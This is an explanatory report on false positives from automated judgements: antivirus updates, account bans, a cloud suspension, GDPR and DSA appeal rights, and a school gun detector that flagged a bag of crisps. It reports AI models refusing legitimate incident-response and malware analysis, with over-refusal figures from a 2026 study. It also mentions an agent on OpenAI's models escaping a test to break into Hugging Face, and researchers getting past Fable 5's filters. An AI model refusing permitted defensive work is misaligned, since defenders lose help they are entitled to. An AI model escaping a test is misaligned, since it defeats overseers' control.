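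### McAfee's update of 2010

The best-known antivirus false positive occurred on 21 April 2010, when the security company McAfee sent its business customers a routine update that mistook svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run many basic services, for a virus called Wecorl. The error affected computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, which was then very common in offices. When the antivirus program quarantined the file, many of these computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

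McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction. Technicians had to visit each machine, start it in a restricted mode and restore the file by hand.

McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers. In that estimate, a hospital group with thousands of broken computers would count as one customer. News reports at the time said that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school and health system crashed, and that hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and turned away emergency patients without serious injuries. The Australian supermarket chain Coles closed some shops because its tills stopped working. McAfee later admitted that its tests before release had not covered the affected combination of Windows and antivirus version.

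Both McAfee and Microsoft misjudged a standard part of Windows, and both had a corrected update ready the same day. The main difference was whether the affected computers could still download it. Windows generally keeps running and stays online without the two root certificates that Microsoft's software removed, but a computer without svchost.exe, which McAfee's removed, could not download the repair. The severity of a false positive therefore depends heavily on what the software removes, which a vendor's error rate doesn't measure.

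Defender made a milder error involving the same Windows component in November 2025. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) warned staff and students that Defender was flagging harmless activity in svchost.exe and PowerShell, a tool for running commands. The university traced the problem to a recent update. Affected computers showed repeated notifications, and some webcams may have stopped working.

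### Why the CrowdStrike outage was a different kind of failure

Discussions of these incidents often mention the outage of 19 July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. As in the McAfee case, the company sent a faulty file to its customers' machines, withdrew it soon afterwards (this time after 78 minutes), and left technicians to repair many of the computers by hand.

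But CrowdStrike's software crashed Windows because of a faulty update, not because it had classified something legitimate as a threat. The update contained new instructions for detecting a technique that attackers use. These instructions referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. It therefore tried to read memory that it should not have, and Windows crashed before the software could classify any file or user.

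A higher detection threshold, or an analyst approving each quarantine, can prevent some false positives, but neither would have prevented the crash, which didn't involve a quarantine. Better testing, and sending an update to a small share of computers first, would help prevent both. A count of the harm from automated security judgements should exclude the 8.5 million computers that crashed, because otherwise the total would mostly reflect a programming error.

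### One verdict on every machine

Mistakes in a central update happen together, because every computer applies the same pattern to the same file. The earlier false-positive calculation did not account for this, since it treated each mistake as a separate event.

Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and on any given day each has a 1 in 10,000 chance that its antivirus program will wrongly remove something important (the numbers are invented). If the errors are independent, about one computer a day has a problem, and the help desk can fix it. If they are perfectly correlated, nothing goes wrong for 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 computers have the same problem on the same morning. Both cases average one computer a day, so a vendor that publishes only an average false-positive rate would report the same figure for both. The standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number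 varies, is about 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Real errors fall somewhere in between. McAfee's update broke only computers with a particular version of Windows, which may be why about two thirds of the computers at Michigan kept working. Still, correlation undermines the usual precautions. A company keeps a backup server in case the main one fails, but if they run the same antivirus program, both can lose the same file. Products from different vendors are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, so the two that raised no alert on 3 May were useful evidence that something was wrong with Defender's alert. They did not stop Defender from deleting the certificates.

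Local analysts were in a weak position too. By the time Vishwakarma posted his answer, the update had been out for more than eight hours. An analyst on duty at 04:00 would have seen a severe alert from a normally reliable product, but the key fact, whose fingerprint it was, was on another company's website. If the analyst had restored the certificates by hand, Defender could have removed them again at the next scan unless it was also told to ignore them. With Safe Links, analysts had even less to review because customers could not correct Microsoft's classification at its source.

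Airlock Digital argues that certificate authorities, operating systems and security vendors make many decisions about trust before an organisation makes its own. It recommends allowlisting, a product it sells, which lets a computer run only programs the organisation has approved. Allowlisting would help against malware signed with stolen certificates, but it would not have prevented the deletions, because nearly every organisation that uses Defender would have put it on the approved list.

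Microsoft was best placed to catch the error because it maintains the list of root certificates that Windows trusts automatically. Before releasing the update, it could have checked whether the new detection matched anything on that list.

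## What happens when an automated judgement shuts people out, and what recourse do they have?

Microsoft's corrected update restored the deleted certificates without users having to request it. But someone who loses an account usually has to appeal to the company that closed it, and may be cut off from their email, photographs or customers while they wait.

### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a stay-at-home father in San Francisco, known publicly only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen, painful penis to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a New York Times article, describes how Google's tool for finding images of child abuse flagged him as a criminal.

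Companies search for such images by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, or by using a classifier, a model that judges what a new picture shows. Mark's photographs were new, so a classifier must have flagged them. This was in effect a benign trigger, because the classifier correctly recognised a naked child, but the innocent explanation was in a conversation with a nurse.

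According to the digital rights group EFF, Google employees looked at the flagged photo and then at Mark's entire collection of family pictures. Google closed his account, and the police opened an investigation. The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* reports that he lost nearly a decade of contacts, emails and photos, along with his phone plan. Many other services use an email address or phone number to confirm who someone is, so losing both can also lock a person out of accounts outside Google.

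The San Francisco police found that "no crime" had occurred, and police in Houston cleared another father in a similar position. Mark sent Google the police finding, but Google refused his appeal. It still refused when the New York Times asked about the case, 18 months after he took the photographs. Google's reviewers had looked at the pictures without knowing why he took them. The police could find out, but Google did not have to accept their conclusion.

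### Banned from Instagram

From 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes four of them, and CTV News reports a similar case in Canada:

| User | Meta's accusation | Time shut out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yassmine Boussihmed, dress shop owner, Netherlands | Breaking "account integrity" rules | About four months | Meta restored the shop's account after the BBC asked about it |
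| "Lucia", 21, Texas | Child sexual exploitation | Just over two weeks | Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC asked |
| Duncan Edmonstone, cancer patient, England | Breaking cybersecurity rules | 12 days | Meta restored the account |
| "Ryan", former teacher, London | Child sexual exploitation | Two to three months | Meta apologised and restored the account, then banned him again |
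| Talon Doak, DJ, Calgary | Child sexual exploitation | About 130 days at the time of the report | No answer to his appeal |

Boussihmed lost more than 5,000 followers and some of her clients. Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost contact with the private support groups he calls his lifeline. Lucia never learned which post caused the ban. She suspects a picture of herself and a friend, both 21, in bikini tops, because she thinks they look a little younger than they are.

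Ryan's case is the most troubling because a person apparently checked it. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that in June a human moderator concluded he had broken the rules. At the end of July, Instagram told him it had made a mistake. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, he lost his Instagram account again, along with his Facebook account. He got back into Facebook two days later but was still locked out of Instagram.

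These cases can't show how often Meta bans people wrongly. More than 500 people contacted the BBC and over 36,000 signed a petition, but some of them may have deserved their bans. Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. It said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, Meta would have wrongly accused 6,350 people.

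### A business without its cloud provider

Railway runs websites and programs for about three million users and rented part of its computing from Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's account. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as a mistaken automated action that affected many customers.

TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* reports that Google had detected a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across a large number of accounts. Criminals often mine on computers that someone else pays for. Some of Railway's users may have been doing so, and a detector that treats each account as a single customer would have attributed the mining to Railway. This is only a guess, as Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it in May.

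The two companies' accounts also conflict over whether Google warned customers. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact customers beforehand, but TechRadar learned that Google had warned affected users about suspicious activity. Perhaps Google warned other customers but not Railway, or nobody at Railway saw the message.

Google reversed the decision quickly. Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC, and staff found the cause at 22:19. By 22:22 they had filed an urgent ticket and reached their account manager at Google, and they had access again at 22:29.

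The outage still lasted about eight hours, because the suspension had stopped Railway's machines and disconnected its disks. The disks were ready at 23:54, and the network came back at about 01:30. Railway also ran programs on its own hardware and on Amazon's cloud, and those kept running. But the directory that Railway's network used to find them was at Google, so users could no longer reach them once the network's stored copies of it expired. Then the code-hosting service GitHub began automatically limiting Railway's requests, which had surged during the recovery, and some users could not log in.

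Railway accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one provider. It was an unusually important customer, and TechRadar cites a report that it spends an eight-figure sum with Google every year. Google says a team member reviews appeals from ordinary Google Cloud customers and usually replies within two business days. A 19-minute suspension can cause an eight-hour outage, so a suspension lasting two days could ruin a small company.

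### AI models that block defenders

AI companies also shut people out, usually by blocking individual requests. Their filters are meant to stop criminals from using a model to write malware or break into computers, but security staff have to discuss the same things to stop an attack.

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent was running on OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test. Investigators had to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first sent the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused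 a large part of that work".

Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, says the switch delayed the response, though the length of the delay is not public. Most organisations lack the staff and hardware that allowed Hugging Face to change models in the middle of an attack.

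Cisco Talos calls such delays the "safety penalty" and advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. Hugging Face, however, says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

Anthropic did not intend to block this kind of work. When it brought Fable 5 back in July, it published a list that classes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. But an investigator's request can contain the same malicious code as an attacker's, and a filter that checks only the text may be unable to tell the two requests apart. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* was warning that the filters might interrupt malware analysis.

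### Why the companies accept these errors

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin catches more harmful requests, and someone who gets slightly past the filter will probably reach only harmless material. This approach matches the low threshold in the earlier table, with higher recall and lower precision.

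In June, after Amazon researchers found a way past the filters, Anthropic trained another classifier. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Whether the margin is justified depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Cisco Talos argues that freely available models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so the filters slow down defenders while attackers use another model. Anthropic's own tests lend this some support, because several weaker models, including a freely available one, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. But those vulnerabilities were routine, and the argument for a wide margin is stronger for the difficult ones that only the best models can find.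 Anthropic says it most wants to keep those from attackers.

Error rates are hard to establish, and the most direct measurement is of models that are now old. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. All the requests were legitimate, so these are false-positive rates, although the study also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals.

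Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* advises organisations to track how often Fable 5 hands their requests to the older model. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't an error rate. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as promising around 60% fewer interruptions per session in its coding tool with the newer Fable 5.1. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives. However, Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities, so some of the drop may come from looser rules rather than a more accurate filter.

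### Proving who is asking

A model can't verify from a request alone whether the person is authorised to make it, but a company can check who its customers are. Anthropic's verification programme gives approved security professionals access with fewer blocks, at one of three levels. Individuals can apply only for the basic level, and every organisation seeking the highest level goes through a detailed review conducted with the US government.

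Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, so an organisation that applied on the first day of a similar attack might get its answer after the attack was over. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that investigates incidents for other companies needs separate permission to do so. Anthropic may turn down an applicant whose identity it can't confirm, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

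OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Its *Cyber Safety* warns that the system may occasionally flag legitimate activity. Users can verify their identity for higher-risk security work, and OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals. Another approach is to share a model's results but not the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that a user who receives only a security patch or an alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Sharing only results helps someone who needs to fix a known program more than an investigator who doesn't yet know what to ask.

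### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

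Railway could not have used Article 22, because it protects individuals, not companies. One blocked request to an AI model would rarely be significant enough for the article to apply, but losing ten years of email or a shop's main sales channel might well be, depending on the circumstances.

Another obstacle is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If Google had closed a European father's account after its employees examined the photographs, it could have argued that people made the decision. Article 22 would then not protect him, even if the employees were wrong.

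Courts have sometimes rejected the argument that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

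The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now let software make most significant decisions, provided they inform the person and offer a way to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should make token reviews harder to defend.

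The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead.

### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act suits people like Boussihmed better, because it applies whether software or a person made the original decision. An online platform that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months afterwards, and must reverse mistaken decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

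Businesses can complain too. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to court or, under Article 21, to a certified dispute body, whose decision the platform does not have to follow.

Article 20 covers only services that spread users' content to the public, and it exempts most small companies. Instagram is covered, but private email, photo backup and cloud hosting generally are not, so neither Mark nor Railway could have relied on it, even in Europe. The UK has no direct equivalent, though its Online Safety Act requires platforms to have a complaints procedure for users they suspend over illegal content. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not give a locked-out user a right to appeal.

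Enforcement is another problem. Boussihmed lives in the Netherlands, where the Digital Services Act was fully in force, but she recovered her shop's account only after a journalist contacted Meta. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the rules on appeals, partly because users did not seem able to submit explanations or supporting evidence.

### Why appeals fail

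Companies often withhold the evidence, so the user has to guess what to explain. If Lucia was right about the bikini picture, she could have resolved the case by proving her friend's age. But if Meta told every banned user which image its software had flagged and why, people who share abuse images could learn what the software misses.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for initially hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards. It did not tell users when these limited their use of the model to develop other advanced AI models. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that "visible safeguards can be probed", so they take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It later apologised and made the safeguards visible. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives because of continuing changes to the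 filters. Openness may therefore make safeguards somewhat less accurate, but users can't challenge a restriction they don't know exists.

European law requires at least some explanation. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspends a user over their content must state the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles people affected by automated decisions to an explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. This confidential review would protect a detection method better than publishing it, but few people will go to court over a suspended Instagram account.

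The appeal may also be automated. The petition against Meta alleges that the company uses AI to handle appeals and that users can reach a person only by paying for a subscription. Meta has not commented on either claim. If the same model reviews the same post twice, it will probably repeat its mistake. A human reviewer has this problem too if they see only the information the software used.

Reviewers also have reason to expect that most people who appeal are guilty. In a hypothetical case, a service bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. All 50 innocent users appeal, and so do 300 of the 950 guilty ones. A reviewer who rejects every appeal without reading it will be right 86% of the time but will leave all 50 innocent users locked out. A manager who measures only overall accuracy might not notice the problem.

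A company that readmits someone who abuses children may face a public scandal, while wrongly rejecting one user usually does it little harm. The harm is greater if the user is a major customer or a journalist calls, which may be why Railway needed 19 minutes and Boussihmed about four months.

Finally, a lockout can cut people off from the evidence they need for their appeal. Mark's emails and photographs were in the account Google had closed. Google Cloud tells suspended customers that they must appeal to regain access to their data, so a company may have to win its appeal before it can read the activity logs that would prove its innocence.

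## Why did a gun alert that staff had cancelled still bring armed police to a school?

At a high school in Maryland in October 2025, people checked a false gun alert within two minutes and cancelled it. Police still arrived seventeen minutes later, and officers with their guns drawn handcuffed four students. In this case people reviewed the alert before it led to harm, whereas when software wrongly bans someone from an online service, a person usually looks at the case only after the ban, if at all.

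Taki Allen, 16, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with other students, waiting for a ride home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The school's Gun Detect software, made by Omnilert, searches camera footage for visible firearms. It flagged what Allen was holding as a gun.

### Minute by minute

Most of the clock times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police. The others come from the students' lawsuit, as summarised in Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026).

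| Time (p.m.) | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:30 | The four students are talking outside the school | Lawsuit |
| 7:04 | Omnilert issues an alert | School district |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it | School district |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | School district |
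| By 7:21 | Six police cars have surrounded the students | Lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | School district |

The two versions differ by a few minutes on when police arrived, but they agree that the cancellation came first. The students say officers ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen says police also bent him over the hood of a car, Griffin (2025) reports in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Police found no gun. About three minutes after detaining the students, officers noticed the crisp bag and worked out what had happened, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*.

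The district says the first officer was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". That description left out that software had flagged a possible weapon and that three people had already rejected the alert.

### How an alert was supposed to reach the police

The software estimates how likely an object is to be a gun. If the estimate passes a threshold, a reviewer checks the alert before it reaches the school district. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) explains that customers can do this first review themselves or pay Omnilert to do it, and that Baltimore County chose to pay.

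Omnilert's reviewers forward anything that still looks suspicious to the district's safety office. Trained staff there either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nothing more should happen. This procedure kept humans in the loop because it required two sets of people to agree before police came.

However, the alert also went to people who had no part in that decision. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district says everyone outside the safety office gets alerts only "for awareness". Shortly before the system started in 2023, the head of school safety said alerts would go to administrators, school resource officers and the police because "seconds matter", according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023).

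The awareness list created a second route to the police without review. Anyone on the list could look at the picture, decide it showed a gun and call for help. Cancelling the alert closed the case in Omnilert's system but could not remove the picture from recipients' phones.

### Where the checks failed

Omnilert's reviewers were the first people who could have stopped the alert. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the students allege that they looked at the image, missed the mistake and forwarded it. The image was evidently ambiguous, since state investigators described an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", held at an angle near the hip or pocket. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*.

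A reviewer at a company in another state would not have known that practice had just ended or that the coach had been handing out crisps. Reviewers also have good reason to forward doubtful cases, since people could die if they miss a real gun, and the district will check again. That second check may make reviewers less strict about which alerts they forward.

In the district's own review, three people correctly judged the alert to be false in about two minutes, and the system sent a second text message saying the alert was cancelled.

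The principal missed that message at first. She had opened the link in the first text, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation text. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to contact safety staff and spoken with police, who said they had already cleared the grounds.

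The police could also have caught the error. One of the three people who cancelled the alert represented the police department, and at least nine of that person's colleagues had received it. But the resource officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours, and apparently nobody there checked whether the alert was still active. The department has since reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

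Training may have been another weakness. Officials told investigators that principals and their assistants had received in-person training before the system went live, but the officials had no attendance logs to prove it. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. It is unclear whether the principal knew that her alerts were for awareness only and that she should contact the safety office, not the resource officer.

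### What investigators found and what the students allege

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigates complaints about the state's schools, reported on the case in November 2025. On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

| Question | Inspector general's findings | Students' allegations |
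|---|---|---|
| What set off the alert? | The movement and position of Allen's hand, and a reflective object | The software mistook the crisp bag for a gun, with 90% confidence |
| Why did police come? | The principal overlooked the cancellation, and weak procedures let a cancelled alert reach police as a possible threat | The principal took no steps to check the alert, and officers relied on it |
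| Were staff prepared? | The district could not prove that it had trained administrators | The district lacked adequate procedures for cancelled alerts |
| How often is the system wrong? | Fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the district required police | More than 99% of alerts were false positives |

The two accounts conflict most directly over the principal. The students say she did nothing to verify the alert, while the inspector general's report says she tried to reach safety staff. Both could be true if she tried only after reporting the alert to the resource officer. Phone records might show whether she did. The students also quote a text she later sent to colleagues, which read "It was a bag of chips" and ended with laughing emojis. The text may help explain the students' anger, but it has little bearing on why police came.

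If the hand and the angle caused the alert, as the inspector general's first finding suggests, training the software to recognise crisp bags would not help much, because a phone or a water bottle held the same way might also look like a gun.

The 90% figure probably overstated the chance of a gun. If it were accurate, nine out of ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. But fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts that reached the district even required a call to the police. Unless most of those alerts had much lower scores, the software was greatly overconfident. A reviewer who saw "90%" beside a blurry picture would have had reason to forward it.

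Investigators also looked into complaints that the software singles out students of colour and found no evidence of bias. According to The Baltimore Banner, they reasoned that the software detects objects and doesn't take race or gender into account. Comparing false alarms between groups would provide stronger evidence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disputes the finding and asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which examining the software can't answer.

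One officer allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The students claim unlawful detention, unlawful search and negligence. They want damages and an order stopping the county and its schools from using Gun Detect until both have proper procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations. *Omnilert*, a case summary by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, adds that an AI alert alone should never justify a search.

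### What Omnilert, the district and the police say

Omnilert says its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. Since the students sued, the company has declined to discuss the lawsuit but has said it is "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced".

The company's defence is reasonable for the software alone, because a detector that must catch real guns will sometimes flag other things, and this one was never meant to call the police by itself. The defence is less convincing for the service as a whole. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the district set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, and customers pay for monitoring so that people will catch the software's mistakes. The students also quote marketing material in which Omnilert promises that the system can tell guns from "cell phones,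 hand tools, common office objects and more".

According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire*, the police said that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally" given the information they had. That may be fair to the officers, who had heard that someone had a weapon, but the department as a whole had better information than they did.

The school district said the inspector general's report supported its own account. It accepted the report's recommendations to reconsider how many people receive alerts, to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and to train school executives and police twice a year. The district told WMAR-2 News that it had retrained all administrators in November 2025 (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

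Training may help a principal notice a cancellation, but it doesn't give the district a way to recall officers. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. The students' lawyers propose that police dispatchers receive cancellations automatically and check an alert's status before sending officers.

An Omnilert alert brought police to a second school in the county on 7 November, less than three weeks after Kenwood. Gwilliam (2025), in *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun*, reports that officers moved students at Parkville High School while they searched the building, and found no threat. The principal said police had ordered the search as a precaution. There is no indication that anyone had cancelled this alert, so it may have been an ordinary false alarm rather than a repeat of what went wrong at Kenwood.

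### A gun the software missed

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's software missed a real gun at another school. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old brought a handgun into Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and the software raised no alert before he fired. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, injured another student and then shot himself.

School officials said the gun was too far from the camera for an accurate reading, while Omnilert's chief executive said it was not visible to the cameras. A more sensitive setting or a better camera might detect a distant gun, but neither would help if the gun was not visible to any camera.

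In May 2026, the injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system, claiming that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much its software depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and a clear view of the weapon. This is an allegation, as are the claims in the Kenwood lawsuit.

The missed gun at Antioch might be a reason to lower the alert threshold, and the false alert at Kenwood a reason to raise it, but one case of each error isn't enough to decide where to set it. Recall also can't be calculated from one missed gun. The Baltimore County district says Omnilert has helped prevent bad outcomes in some cases. It showed some of these cases to Jones, but its public statement describes none of them.

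Schools can suffer from alert fatigue too. An investigation into the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 21 people, found that frequent notifications had desensitised staff to the school's emergency alerts. Bruggeman (2022) reports in *Uvalde school’s alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* that this and poor Wi-Fi made it harder for teachers to lock their classrooms in time. People sent those alerts through a system called Raptor to report police activity nearby. They were not mistakes by a gun detector, but false gun alerts could have the same effect, and Uvalde's schools now use Omnilert.

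### New York's subway scanners

New York tested a different kind of weapon detector in 2024. The scanners, made by Evolv, use electromagnetic sensors to look for weapons on people who walk between two posts, so they can find a concealed gun that a camera can't see. The New York Police Department tried them for 30 days at 20 subway stations and reported these totals:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
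| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |

The scanners gave 118 false alarms, about 4.3% of scans. Another 12 alarms led to a knife, but the police did not say whether the knives were illegal. At the same false-alarm rate, a school that scanned 1,500 students every morning would wrongly stop about 64 of them a day. A school's rate could be higher, because students carry laptops and metal pencil cases, or lower, because stations are full of electrical equipment. Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025) suggests that the electricity and crowds in the stations overwhelmed the scanners.

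The absence of guns in the subway pilot's 2,749 scans is weak evidence that the scanners failed, though critics often treat it as proof and AmmoLand's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Bag of Doritos for a Pistol* emphasizes it. If one passenger in 10,000 carries a gun, even a perfect scanner would most likely find none in that many scans. The pilot gives a reasonable estimate of false alarms in the subway but provides almost no evidence about how many guns the scanners would miss.

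There is better evidence that Evolv's scanners miss knives. Education Week (2023) describes a district where a student stabbed a classmate with a knife that the scanners had apparently missed. The district switched to slower, ordinary metal detectors and bag scanners at its high school but kept Evolv's scanners for younger children.

### Why there is no false-alarm rate for a whole school

The police could calculate a false alarm rate for the subway scanners by dividing false alarms by scans, because each scan checks one person. Omnilert's software monitors thousands of cameras continuously, so it has no obvious equivalent to the number of scans.

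The inspector general's figures cover alerts, which are only part of the data needed to calculate a false-alarm rate. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of what the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

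Suppose the district received 3,000 alerts in those two years. (The Baltimore Banner says only that there were thousands.) The software would then have flagged about 75,000 objects, or roughly 100 a day. If almost all of them were harmless, the same performance could give any of these figures:

- If the software checks one image a second from each of 7,000 cameras, it makes about one mistake in six million images.
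- Each camera causes a false flag about once every 70 days.
- Each of the 165 schools gets about nine alerts a year, nearly all of them unnecessary.
- More than 99% of the alerts that reach the district do not require police.

A salesperson could accurately quote the first figure and a lawyer the last, but the third is probably the most useful to a principal. It also suggests that a principal would have little practice in handling alerts. The number of cameras is uncertain too, because the district says "over 7,000" and the inspector general counted 9,500.

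It is also unclear which alerts were mistakes. Matthews points out that the software was not necessarily wrong when an alert did not require police, since some alerts involved replica weapons, such as a realistic toy gun (a benign trigger), or objects that deserved a closer look. The students counted these alerts together with the one for the crisp bag when they claimed that more than 99% were false positives.

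Guns are also very rare in schools. When Baltimore County, a district of about 110,000 students, began using the software in November 2023, staff had found three guns in its schools, presumably since that school year began. Omnilert's software can detect only guns in plain sight, so some of those three may never have been visible to a camera. A district might go years without a true alert, and it couldn't count the guns that both the software and the staff missed.

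A controlled test could measure both kinds of error, for example by having testers carry guns and harmless objects past cameras at different distances and in different light. But companies can present such tests selectively. IPVM, a security industry research group, compared the full results of one test of Evolv's scanners with the published summary. The summary averaged eight assessments of different weapons into one score, which hid the weak results. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of misleading customers about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv settled and agreed not to make unsupported claims.

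School districts could publish their own counts of alerts, cancellations and police calls, as the students' lawyers recommend. The inspector general's figures for Baltimore County became public only because people complained about the system and the state investigated.

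## Which people are wrongly flagged more often?

Bias here means a difference in error rates between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Software can make more mistakes about one group than another even if it has no data on who belongs to which, and the only way to find out is to count the mistakes for each group. Investigators found no evidence of bias in the gun detector at Kenwood, reasoning that the software looks for objects and takes no account of race, but that reasoning doesn't rule out a difference in error rates.

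Suppose a company records 10,000 logins by office staff and 10,000 by staff who travel, and attackers are behind 20 of the logins in each group (the numbers are invented):

| | Office staff | Travelling staff |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' logins | 20 | 20 |
| Attackers' logins flagged | 15 | 15 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Legitimate logins flagged | 50 | 499 |
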